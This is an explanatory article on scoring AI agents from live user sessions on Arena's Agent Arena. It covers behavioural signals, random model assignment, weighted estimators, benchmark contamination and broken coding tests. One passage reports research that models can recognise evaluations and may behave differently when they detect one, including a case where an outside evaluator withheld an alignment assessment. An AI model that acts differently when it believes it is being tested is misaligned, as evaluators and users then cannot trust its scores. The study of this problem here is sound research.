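# Scoring AI agents on live user tasks: behavioural metrics and the problems of combining them

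## From fixed tests to live agent sessions

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web search, over many steps. Developers and buyers want to know which models make good agents, and for years they usually relied on fixed benchmarks, which are sets of tasks chosen in advance and marked in a set way. Since 2023, evaluators have also had people bring their own tasks, and have collected those people's judgements or observed their behaviour. In June 2026, Arena (formerly LMArena), which runs several widely cited public rankings, extended this approach with Agent Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by what happens while they work for real users.

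### One session and its parts

Suppose a bakery owner opens Arena's Agent Mode and asks for a one-page website with opening hours and a price list. A language model on its own could only write code for her to copy. The harness, the software around the model, lets it build the site by supplying a system prompt (the model's standing instructions), tools, memory, and a control loop that feeds each tool's output back to the model.

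The agent writes a file and runs a command to preview the page. The command fails because the agent mistyped a folder name. The agent corrects the command, runs it again and the page loads. The owner types a message saying that the prices should be in a table and that the shop closes on Mondays. The agent fixes both. She clicks approve, downloads the files and leaves.

That continuous stretch of work is a session. If she had then asked for a logo, the same session would have contained a second task. The trace is the full record of the session, including every message, tool call, error and output. In this trace, an evaluator can find one failed command, one retry, one correction that the user accepted, one approval and one download. A signal is a behavioural measure of this sort, computed the same way across many traces. One signal, steerability, measures whether the agent acts successfully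 on a user's corrections.

None of these signals directly measures whether the page is good. The owner may have looked at a price table only on her laptop and approved it, even though it displays badly on a phone. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies social scientists' vocabulary for this gap to language models. It treats a capability as a construct, a quality that, unlike height, cannot be measured directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named after. One standard check is whether scores meant to measure the same construct agree, so a model with above-average results on one mathematics test should do well on another. The other is whether scores for different constructs are less closely related.

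Fixed benchmarks have this problem too, although the weak links between their tasks and the qualities they claim to measure differ from those in live sessions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, warns that weak links in benchmarks lead to poorly supported claims and misdirected research.

### Four ways to evaluate, and what each gives up

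| Method | What the evaluator holds constant | What the evaluator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | The questions, the answer key, the marking | Tools, long tasks, requests with no single right answer |
| Fixed tasks in a resettable environment | The task, the starting state of the computer, the final check | Users' own tasks, and usually the users |
| Live head-to-head votes | The request and the judge, which both models share | A repeatable task set, and an answer key |
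| Observed work sessions with one agent | The rule that assigns models to sessions | A shared task, an answer key, and the opponent |

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) observes that fixed questions with known answers became the most common method partly because they are cheap and anyone can rerun them. As a way to score an agent, they leave out nearly everything that happened in the bakery session.

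The second method puts the agent on a computer in a known state, lets it act, checks the result and resets the machine for the next candidate. OSWorld does this for desktop tasks. Some benchmarks of this type also simulate a user. In τ-bench a second language model plays the user in conversation, and in τ²-bench the simulated user can also act on the environment it shares with the agent. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) points out a drawback, which is that how closely such tests match real people's judgements depends materially on how the simulator was built. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark with frozen tasks and personas, treats Agent Arena as a complement. Live feedback reflects users' real expectations, while frozen tasks let evaluators repeat a comparison against explicit requirements.

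The third and fourth methods differ more than they seem to, because a voter comparing two answers only has to pick the better one, while a user with one agent has to judge it against expectations that change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured this change in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using 1,260,967 blind votes from Chatbot Arena, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters can choose a winner, call a tie or reject both answers. For the same unchanged pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and the mean share was 17.1%. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Individual voters also became harsher over time, so the arrival of harsher new voters can't fully explain the rise.

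The monthly figure comes from votes on chat answers and shouldn't be applied to agent work, but the mechanism behind it does apply. A 60% approval rate in June may not mean the same thing as 60% in December, even for the same model. Part of the drift can be corrected because it was largely common to all models. When Chen and colleagues subtracted month effects estimated from other models' pairs, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Comparing models only with others in use at the same time gives much of the same protection.

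### Why evaluators looked beyond fixed benchmarks

The best-documented trouble is in coding. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. The model is given a description of an issue and the code from before a human fixed it, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests. A problem counts as solved only if the tests that used to fail now pass and those that used to pass still do. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to weed out unfair ones.

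Faulty problems remained after this filtering. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had material faults. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one test imports a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that names the function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that nobody had asked for.

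The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems in the audit. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of those would score about 84%, so the best score at the time, 80.9%, left only about three points for honest progress.

Another problem is contamination, which means that test material has leaked into the training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) for up to 15 turns per problem. Each model could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from the task's identifier alone. This proves that the models had been exposed to some of the test material. OpenAI also found evidence that models which had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but it is much harder to establish how many points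 of a given score come from exposure.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew the recommendation within a year. Frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI investigators with a human reviewer counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while a separate count, with five engineers reviewing each task, found 249 (34.1%).

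Faulty tests can raise scores as well as lower them. If at least 27.4% of the tasks are broken and the best model fails only 19.7%, then it passes broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the set. A model can pass a broken task when the test is too thin to catch an incomplete fix, which the engineers named as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. It might also pass by remembering the original fix. OpenAI has an interest in these findings because the tests score its own models, but the SWE-bench Verified audit rests on specific public test files that others can inspect.

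Saturation is a slower problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines it as the point where a benchmark can no longer reliably separate the best models. Across 60 benchmarks, age and scale strongly predicted saturation. Keeping the test set private had limited effect, though many people assume it is a safeguard.

Some evaluators also worry that models recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, warns that a model that detects an evaluation may behave better than it would in real use, or may behave worse because it infers that its actions have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes three kinds of cue. The prompt may be formatted like an exam, the model may remember a well-known benchmark such as SWE-bench, or it may work out from the context that someone is probing a particular skill.

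There is decent evidence that models can distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models. At each model's best layer, it separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a replication across 37 open models.

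It is less settled whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being in a test. Much of this research is about safety, and it is a weaker reason to rank working agents on live tasks than leaked answers and broken tests are.

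A bakery owner's request is new, so it can't have leaked in advance, and it doesn't look like an exam. Live requests also don't become too easy over time the way a fixed set of tasks does. But they can still be marked wrongly. A user can approve a broken page, just as a test can pass an incomplete fix, and no engineer will go back to check her judgement.

### From paired votes to observed work

LMSYS, a research organisation, opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes before seeing their names. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over numerical scores because they saw no easy way to get a large crowd to follow one grading rubric.

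To turn the votes into a ranking they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model $m$ a strength $\xi_m$ and sets the probability that $m$ beats a rival $m'$ at

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}.$$

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a model that leads by one unit has a chance of about 73%. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models that were never compared directly still get comparable scores, as long as they have opponents in common. Since the platform shows some pairs more often than others, the procedure weights each vote to correct for how often its pair came up.

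By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, and the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns. That may be enough for judging chat, but such short conversations are very different from an agent session that includes a failed command, a correction and a download.

The next platforms collected votes on tasks closer to real work. Copilot Arena, which a team at Carnegie Mellon University developed with Chatbot Arena's creators, let programmers compare models inside a code editor while asking for help with the code they were working on. WebDev Arena had models build web applications. Its successor, Code Arena, followed in November 2025, according to an announcement dated the 12th and reproduced by TestingCatalog.

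In Code Arena the models already work as agents. They create, read and edit files through tool calls, and the platform logs every action. In Arena's example, the request is for a text editor with a dark mode. The models build their versions, and the evaluator tries them out and votes based on functionality, usability and fidelity to the request. Arena started the leaderboard from zero, reasoning that the old votes came from a different environment with different scoring. By late 2025 Arena had full traces of the agents' work but still ranked them by votes on the result.

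### Computer Agent Arena

In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the paired vote to whole desktop tasks. Their agents mostly look at screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard. A user picks Windows or Ubuntu, starts from one of more than 600 prepared setups or uploads files, and writes a task, such as sending a CV to a particular Slack channel. Two anonymous agents carry it out in parallel on identical virtual machines. The user watches both recordings, marks each as correct or incorrect and picks the better one.

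The team kept 2,201 of 3,418 votes, covering twelve agents. Of the 1,058 users, 821 were paid participants from Prolific, a recruitment service, so many of the "real-world" tasks came from people paid to think of them. The judgements look fairly consistent. When three annotators labelled the same 100 recordings, Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.72 for preference and 0.78 for correctness.

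Claude Sonnet 4 came first with a score of 1167, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 829. On this scale, an agent with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. Users judged that even Claude Sonnet 4 completed only 52.0% of its tasks correctly. All twelve agents are from 2025 or earlier, and their order matters less now than how it compares with their order on fixed benchmarks.

Only some of the differences fit the paper's description of "striking ranking reversals". The five agents in its comparison rank in almost the same order on OSWorld as in the user votes, with only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5 trading places. The rankings differ more on WebVoyager, a web-browsing benchmark, where OpenAI's Operator comes first. The user votes put it behind both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5. The sharpest contrast is for CoAct-1, an agent that can write code and call tools as well as click.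 Its reported score on a verified version of OSWorld was 60.1%, but users marked 41.8% of its runs correct, and it placed fifth, based on only 110 votes.

Wang and colleagues attribute CoAct-1's result to a habit of using code when clicking would have been better, with errors that did not appear in the recording. But if users judge a screen recording, the evaluation also puts an agent that works off screen at a disadvantage, however good its work is.

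The choice of tasks also mattered. The team split 1,000 user tasks into those that resembled OSWorld's and those that did not, and the agents ranked differently on the two groups. UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's.

Correctness was the leading predictor of which agent users preferred. When both agents had succeeded, fewer steps or faster responses made no consistent difference. Agents that asked the user one or two questions had the highest win rates, ahead of those that asked none or many. This correlation doesn't prove that asking helps, because a vague task could easily cause both the questions and the failure. Among 100 cases the team examined more closely, some users preferred an agent that had failed, because it had understood the request, made partial progress or tried to correct itself. A single preference vote therefore mixes the user's judgement of the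 outcome with their judgement of how the agent worked.

### Dropping the opponent

Comparing two agents side by side gets harder as sessions lengthen. The bakery owner's correction made sense only for the page in front of her, so a second agent would have needed different corrections, and working with both would have taken twice her attention. Some actions also shouldn't happen twice. Arena's *Product Changelog* records that Agent Mode could push code to a user's GitHub repository from August 2026 and act in services such as Gmail from October, and few people want two agents to answer the same email. Comparing two single images still takes little effort, and in October Arena added paired image votes to Agent Mode.

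Chen, Malhotra and colleagues ranked agents without a paired opponent before Arena did. Their 2025 paper, *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, reports randomised comparisons on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, over more than 36,000 sessions and 15,000 users. Each new conversation received one version of the agent at random, and the interface asked for a rating out of five stars whenever the agent stopped work. Users rated only about 5% of interactions, so the team trained a statistical model on session features to predict the missing ratings, and used the real ones to correct the model's errors.

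Their results give the best reason in this literature to test agents with live users. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users rated it 7.83% lower. Across the seven kinds of task, the gap in user ratings and the gap in benchmark scores had a weak negative correlation. For an earlier pair, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, the correlation was positive, at 0.66. There are only seven data points, some based on as few as 35 ratings, so the disagreement over GPT-5 is only suggestive. The lack of feedback from the other 95% is a more reliable finding, and any evaluation built on user feedback has to deal with it.

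Agent Arena launched with Agent Mode on 4 June 2026. Arena's *Empowering Users to Get More Done With Agent Mode* calls Agent Arena "the first agentic evaluation built entirely from live behavioral signals". Given the OpenHands study, that claim depends on the word "entirely". Each session goes to one randomly chosen model, which acts as the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call. According to Arena's help page, a thread can run to hundreds of turns, and the user does not learn the model's name even after giving feedback.

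The launch post covers one week of traffic, in which Arena counted 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions, or about 1.25 tasks per session. Writing code was the largest category at 17.5% of tasks, followed by research and lookup (10.8%), planning and brainstorming (10.6%), image and video work (10.2%), document creation (9.1%) and debugging (8.9%). Agents made about 2 million tool calls, including roughly 936,000 shell commands, 550,000 file writes and 275,000 web searches. Users downloaded files more than 50,000 times.

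Sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls, but the number varied widely. The agent used at least one tool in 75.6% of sessions, and the remaining sessions, almost a quarter, were effectively chats. It ran commands in bash, the standard command-line shell, in 41.1% of sessions and searched the web in 27.1%. More than 3,400 sessions contained very long chains of tool calls, and in 8% of recent sessions the final turn had at least a million tokens (word fragments) of input. Most users began by handing over a whole job. After the first response, they took back control far more often than they gave up more of it, as the bakery owner did.

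At launch, Arena computed five signals from the traces and averaged them into one ranking: confirmed success (the user's final approval or disapproval of a task), praise versus complaint in the user's messages, steerability, bash recovery (how quickly the agent gets back to a working command after its own mistake) and tool hallucination (calls to tools that don't exist). The signals don't all come from the same sessions. Bash recovery can be measured only in the 41.1% of sessions with shell commands, and only where a command failed through the model's fault. Steerability can be measured only when the user corrects the agent. The bakery owner left nearly all the evidence an evaluator could want, but someone who asks one question, reads the answer and closes the tab leaves no approval, correction or failed command to count.

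## How random model assignment turns sessions into scores

The bakery owner's session used only one model. Another model might have typed the folder name correctly, or misread her request and needed three corrections. Nobody can observe how the same session would have gone with a different model, so an evaluator has to estimate it to credit a model with a result. Agent Arena estimates this by assigning models at random, a method Arena calls causal tracing.

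When a session opens, the system randomly picks a configuration, which is one choice for each part of the agent that can vary. The user works with that agent, and Arena then computes an outcome for each signal from the trace, such as 1 if the user's final click was an approval and 0 if it was a disapproval. A model's net improvement on a signal is its average outcome minus the average over a baseline pool of models. Its overall score is the average of its net improvements across signals.

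### The effect of choosing a model

Suppose an agent has $K$ components that Arena can vary, such as the main model, the system prompt and the tools. Each session $i$, from 1 to $n$, gets a configuration $T_i$, which lists the option $T_{i,k}$ chosen for each component $k$. The system draws $T_i$ from a sampling distribution $P$, which gives option $t$ for component $k$ the probability $p_{i,k}(t)$. This probability depends on $i$ because it can change between sessions, for instance when a new model is added. $Y_i$ is the session's outcome on one signal.

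Users get configurations drawn from $P$, and Arena measures these against a baseline pool described by a second distribution, $Q$. Arena typically makes $Q$ uniform, so each model has the same weight in the baseline regardless of how many sessions it handled.

The definition of the effect relies on potential outcomes, the results a session would have had under different choices. $Y_i^{k=t}$ is the outcome session $i$ would have had if the system had used option $t$ for component $k$ and left the other components as drawn. The effect of choosing $t$ is

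$$\tau_k(t) = \mathbb{E}_Q\bigl[Y_i^{k=t} - Y_i\bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_Q$ means the expected value when configurations come from the baseline. In words, take sessions with configurations from the baseline pool, swap in option $t$, and see how much the outcome changes on average.

No session shows both sides of that subtraction. But the system picks models without regard to the user or the request, so the sessions that got option $t$ are, on average, like all the others. Their average outcome can therefore stand in for what every session would have produced with $t$:

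$$\tau_k(t) = \mathbb{E}_Q\bigl[Y_i \mid T_{i,k}=t\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_Q\bigl[Y_i\bigr].$$

The vertical bar means "among sessions where". This step, which statisticians call identification, turns a quantity nobody can observe into averages an evaluator can compute. Identification also requires the system to draw each component independently of the others. If one model always came with a better search tool, the model's average would include the tool's contribution.

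At launch, Arena varied only the main model, so $K=1$. With a uniform baseline of $M$ models, where $\mu_t$ is the expected outcome with model $t$, the definition reduces to

$$\tau(t) = \mu_t - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M}\mu_s.$$

If three models have success rates of 70%, 60% and 50%, the pool average is 60% and their scores are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. The top model's score understates its lead over the other two because the pool average includes its own rate. The other two average 55%, so its lead over them is 15 points. In general, in a pool of $M$ models, net improvement is $(M-1)/M$ of a model's lead over the rest, so the difference hardly matters with several dozen models.

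### From uneven sessions to an estimate

In practice, models don't get equal numbers of sessions. Arena corrects for this with a self-normalised estimator:

$$\hat\tau_k(t) = \frac{1}{W_t}\sum_{i \in S_t} w_i Y_i - \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i Y_i.$$

The hat marks an estimate from data. $S_t$ is the set of sessions that got option $t$, $W_t$ is the sum of their weights, and $W$ is the sum of the weights of all $n$ sessions. The first term is therefore a weighted average for option $t$, and the second is a weighted average for every session. The weight of session $i$ is

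$$w_i = \frac{q_1(T_{i,1})}{p_{i,1}(T_{i,1})} \times \cdots \times \frac{q_K(T_{i,K})}{p_{i,K}(T_{i,K})}.$$

Each component has one ratio, which compares how common the session's choice for that component is in the baseline, $q$, with how likely the system was to draw that choice, $p$.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 sessions, the model with 70% success gets 500 and the other two get 250 each. The unweighted success rate over all sessions is 62.5%, because the best model handled half of them, and that model would score only +7.5 against this average. Each session's weight is a third divided by its model's share of the sessions, which gives 2/3 for the best model and 4/3 for the others. Each model then counts as about 333 sessions, so the weighted average returns to 60% and the best model's score to +10.

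A self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions expected from the sampling probabilities. If the best model was expected to get 500 sessions but got 520 by chance, dividing by the expected number would put its success rate at 72.8%. Dividing by the actual weights gives 70%. This method introduces a slight bias in small samples, which shrinks as sessions accumulate.

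Arena reports a 95% confidence interval of $\hat\tau \pm 1.96\,\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}$, where $\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}$ is the estimated standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary across different random assignments of sessions. For a model with a 70% success rate, the margin is about 2.8 points with 1,000 sessions and about 0.9 with 10,000, ignoring uncertainty in the pool average. These margins cover only chance variation, not errors from a labeller that misreads complaints or users who approve broken pages.

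Arena advises readers to treat two models as basically tied when their intervals overlap a lot. A small overlap is weaker evidence of a tie. For example, if one model scores +5 ± 2 and another +8 ± 2, their intervals overlap between 6 and 7. But if the errors are independent, the margin on the 3-point difference is about 2.8 points, so the interval for the difference just excludes zero. Comparing many models can also produce false differences. 49 models make 1,176 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about 59 pairs would still look different at the 95% level.

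### Older sessions and newer models

Arena also multiplies the weights by a factor that shrinks as sessions age, because conditions change, for example when new models enter. The launch post doesn't give the rate. If the factor halved every 30 days, then on 13 August a session from 4 June would count about a fifth as much as a new one.

The ratio $q/p$ can't correct for the time before a model joins, when its sampling probability is zero and it has no sessions to reweight. Discounting old sessions reduces the resulting bias. Suppose two equally good models would both get 70% approval in June and 66% in August, because users have become harder to please. The older model has half its sessions in each month and averages 68%. The newer one has only August sessions, so it averages 66% and looks 2 points worse. If August sessions count three times as much as June ones, the older model averages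 67% and the false gap falls to 1 point.

Chatbot Arena's voters became harder to please, although nobody has shown how large the effect is in Agent Arena. Comparing models only within the same days would remove this bias without requiring a decay rate, but it would discard some of the information about older models.

### A score that moves with the competition

If a fourth model with an 80% success rate is added to the earlier example, the pool average rises from 60% to 65%. The new model scores +15, and the older models drop from +10, 0 and −10 to +5, −5 and −15, even though users succeed with them as often as before.

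Removing a weak model can change the other models' scores just as much as adding one. At launch, the board had 18 models, and Grok 4.3 was last at −25.1%. If all 18 had been equally likely to be assigned to a session, removing Grok 4.3 would have lowered every other model's score by about 1.5 points.

The pool behind the launch scores can't have been exactly a uniform mix of the models on the board. If it had been, the scores would average zero, but the 18 published scores average about −0.4, which is too far off to be a rounding error. The pool may have included unlisted models, since Arena credits one of its example sessions to an "Anonymous model". Sessions without a signal may also have been left out of the sums, which would give more weight in the baseline to models whose users leave more signals.

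By 13 August, Arena (2026) was ranking 49 models from 1,793,983 sessions. GPT 5.5 (High), which uses a high reasoning setting, had fallen from first at launch to ninth. Two other models from the launch leaderboard had also fallen, but by less.

| Model | Launch, 4 June 2026 | 13 August 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 (High) | +10.7% | +7.73% | −3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +8.1% | +6.89% | −1.2 |
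| GPT 5.5 | +7.5% | +6.35% | −1.2 |

Stronger competition is an obvious possible explanation. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Claude Opus 4.8 joined on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 on 10 June, GPT 5.6 Sol on 13 July and Claude Opus 5 on 29 July. By August, versions of all four ranked above GPT 5.5 (High), and Claude Opus 5 (High) led with +12.19%.

But a change in the pool shifts every older model's score equally, so it can't alter the gaps between them. GPT 5.5 (High)'s lead over GPT 5.5 shrank from 3.2 points at launch to about 1.4 in August. A shift of about 1.2 points in the pool average could explain the drops in Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.5, but the other 1.8 points that GPT 5.5 (High) lost need a different explanation.

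Some of it may be luck, because the model that comes first out of 18 has often had a favourable run of sessions, and its score tends to fall when more data arrive. The mix of tasks could also have changed. When Arena later split the leaderboard into code, chat and office work, Claude Opus 4.7 (High) was eighth overall but third on chat, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT 5.6 Luna ranked more than twenty places lower on chat than on code. With gaps that large, a change in what users ask for could move one model relative to another even if neither model changed. Time-decay weights make the August score reflect mostly recent requests.

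OpenAI could also have changed how it serves the model under the same name, or Arena could have adjusted the harness in a way that favoured some models. Arena lists no new Agent Mode tools between launch and 13 August, so a major change in the tools is unlikely, but a public changelog might omit smaller edits to the system prompt. Redefined signals are also an unlikely cause, since the first recorded redefinition is from 30 September. If users became harsher overall, the model's average and the pool average would fall together, so this would explain little unless users became harsher towards this model in particular.

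Later scores are even harder to compare with the launch scores. By 20 October, Arena showed Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) at +20.35% and GPT-6 Astra (Max) at +15.15%. It had also redefined steerability and bash recovery by then, so the rise from August's top score reflects a new pool and new measurements as well as better models. In November, Arena replaced these percentages with an index.

### What random assignment makes comparable

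In ordinary use, people choose models for reasons connected with the outcome. A programmer might save an expensive model for the bugs that a cheaper one couldn't fix, which would make the expensive model look worse in the company's logs than it is. Random assignment removes this connection, so at the start of a session each model gets the same mix of patient and impatient users and of easy and hard requests, apart from chance differences that shrink with more sessions.

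The comparison covers only people who choose Agent Mode. Arena recommends that mode for complex, multi-step work and its other modes for simple questions, so users select themselves before Arena randomly assigns a model. A model's effect on their sessions may not hold for other groups, such as a company's accountants, however many sessions Arena collects.

Users can't choose the model or find out its name. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes a different rule for paired votes, where both names appear after the user votes. Hiding the name permanently keeps it from influencing feedback in long sessions, where the user gives feedback many times. A user could still recognise a model's style and judge it more kindly. Assignment would still be random, but part of the measured effect would then be brand loyalty.

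Each session normally uses one model, but if a response is likely to fail and leave the session broken, Arena may switch to another model so that the user can continue. Attributing the whole session to the original model would credit it with its replacement's work, while dropping the session would hide a failure that the original model may have caused. When patients change treatment during a medical trial, researchers usually count them in the group to which they were first randomly assigned. This keeps the groups comparable but makes the treatments look more alike than they are. Neither the help page nor the launch post explains how Arena handles these sessions.

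Leaving is a more serious threat than switching. Suppose two models get 100 users each. The better model satisfies 70 users, who approve, and the other 30 disapprove. The weaker model satisfies 50, who approve, while 20 disapprove and the other 30, also unhappy, close the tab without clicking anything. The weaker model's recorded success rate is 50 out of 70, or 71%, slightly above the better model's 70%. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, but it can't recover the judgements of users who left without giving one.

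Restarting a session does less harm. A user who gives up and opens a new session gets a new random draw, so the second session doesn't systematically favour any model. She may arrive annoyed or with a better prompt, but over many restarts this affects all models alike. The abandoned session is still a problem if it ended without any signal. There may also be spillover between sessions, because a user who had an excellent agent yesterday may judge an average one more harshly today. The notation $Y_i^{k=t}$ leaves this out because it assumes a session's outcome depends only on its own configuration.

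### Several tasks in one session

In its work on costs, Arena found that session length also depends on the model, because users engage more with some models than with others. Later tasks in a session cost more, because the agent has to process all the accumulated text at every turn. To keep the comparison fair, Arena counts at most the first three tasks of a session when it measures cost.

Quality scores can be distorted in the same way. Suppose two models both succeed on 70% of first tasks and 50% of later ones. If users of one model always bring three tasks and users of the other always leave after one, the first model averages 56.7% and the second 70%, although they are equally good at every stage. The bias could also go the other way, if the users who stay are mostly the satisfied ones. The launch post describes no limit on tasks for the quality signals. Scoring only the first task would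 restore the balance that randomisation created, but it would leave out most of what happens in long projects. Signals that depend on something the model did, such as making a mistake that the user corrects, have a related problem of post-assignment selection.

Tasks in the same session also share a user, a model and a set of files, so their outcomes aren't independent. If every session had $m$ tasks whose outcomes had a correlation of $\rho$, treating them as independent would understate the variance by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With Agent Arena's average of 1.25 tasks per session and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 1.125, so the intervals would need to be about 6% wider. For ten-task sessions at the same correlation, they would need to be more than twice as wide.

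Arena's formula largely avoids this problem by giving each session one outcome. But Arena defines success for each task, and the launch post doesn't explain how the results of several tasks are combined. A session with a rejected website and an approved logo could count as half a success, or it could take the result of the last task, and these two rules would favour different models.

### More than one component

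The launch post presents causal tracing as a way to separate the contributions of the main model, subagents (other models the main one can call), image generators and other parts of the harness. The launch leaderboard didn't test this, because it varied only the main model. Its scores measure the effects of putting different models into Arena's own harness.

When several components vary, drawing each one independently at random still identifies its average effect. This works even if the components interact, meaning that a model does better with one harness than with another, but the average may then be a poor guide to any particular combination.

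Suppose two models and two harnesses have equal weight in the baseline. Model A succeeds on 80% of tasks in harness 1 and 40% in harness 2, while model B succeeds on 60% in both. Each model averages 60%, which is also the overall average, so both have a net improvement of 0. Harness 1 averages 70%, so its net improvement is 10 points. Adding these effects to the overall average predicts 70% for either model in harness 1. But A succeeds on 80% of tasks there and B on 60%, so a developer who had already chosen harness 1 would want A.

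Evaluators can solve this by scoring each combination of model and harness separately, but 49 models and three harnesses make 147 combinations, each with far fewer sessions. *HarnessTax* (Arena, 2026) tested 21 pairings of models with the coding harnesses Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi. The choice of harness could change the cost significantly even where success rates were similar. The similar success rates give some reason to hope that interactions between model and harness have only a modest effect on success in coding.

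### Net improvement and head-to-head ratings

In a head-to-head vote, both models get the same request, so there is no need to average over easy and hard ones. Even if the bakery owner asks for something nearly impossible, her vote still shows which model did better. In Agent Arena, a request like that counts against whichever model was randomly assigned to it, and these differences in difficulty average out only over a large number of sessions.

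Side-by-side voting is also subject to bias. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two models. It found that voters in these battles favoured the model on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry fit. When an agent works alone, there is no left-side bias, but the user also can't see how another agent might have done better.

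Bradley–Terry assumes each model has a single strength, so it can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Net improvement doesn't need this assumption because it only compares averages. Its units are also more concrete. A 5-point gap in confirmed success means five more approvals per hundred rated sessions, while a gap in Bradley–Terry strength has to be converted into a chance of winning.

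Neither number measures absolute quality. In a Bradley–Terry ranking, adding the same amount to every model's strength leaves all the predicted votes unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. If one model has a 64% chance of beating another, both may build excellent websites or both may build bad ones. The "both are bad" votes in Chatbot Arena give some information about overall quality, but the strengths don't preserve it.

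Net improvement is calculated from absolute results, but subtracting the pool average removes them from the score. A confirmed-success score of +10 could mean a 30% success rate in a pool that averages 20%, or 95% in one that averages 85%. The highest possible score also falls as the pool improves. If the average model succeeded 95% of the time, no model could score above +5. A buyer could recover a model's success rate by adding the pool average back to its confirmed-success score. This wouldn't work for the overall score, which combines approvals with measures such as how many retries an agent needs after a failed command.

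## Task success and user approval

Adding the pool average back to a confirmed-success score gives a model's approval rate, but approval is one of four things people might mean by a successful task. The bakery owner may click approve, or she may type more praise than complaints. The page may pass an automatic test, such as a script checking that every price appears. It may also prove correct and usable later, when customers read it on their phones and arrive during opening hours.

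A user can approve an agent's work, the work can pass automatic tests, and it can hold up in later use, but any of these can happen without the others. For example, a user may approve a price table that displays badly on a phone. Agent Arena measures clicks and messages, while coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified use automatic tests. Buyers mostly care whether the work holds up later, which is hardest to observe because it happens after the session ends.

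### Clicks, compliments and task completion

At launch, Arena gave users approve and disapprove buttons on every turn and counted only the last click in each task. A task where the user rejects four drafts and approves the fifth therefore counts as a confirmed success, the same as one where the user approves the first draft. That suits a buyer who cares only about the final result, but hides how much work the user did to get it.

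The result also depends on where one task ends and the next begins. The owner might approve her website, then ask for an order form and reject it. Arena would record one failure if it treats both requests as a single task, or a success and a failure if it treats them as two. The launch post doesn't explain how Arena separates tasks.

Praise vs. complaint uses the user's messages instead. Arena looks for explicit praise, such as "looks great", and complaints, such as "this is broken", and counts a task as successful if praise outnumbers complaints. Many messages are neither, including the owner's request to put the prices in a table. Complaints and corrections can also be hard to tell apart. The launch post lists "you misunderstood entirely" as a complaint but "you misread the file" as a correction, which counts towards steerability.

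Confirmed success and praise vs. complaint can give different results for the same task. Suppose a user complains twice about a broken order form, gets a working version, writes "perfect" and clicks approve. The task is a confirmed success, but it fails on praise vs. complaint because there are two complaints and only one compliment. This difference is useful because the message count records some of the trouble that the final click leaves out. But the count ignores severity, so three polite remarks outweigh one complaint that the agent deleted the user's photos.

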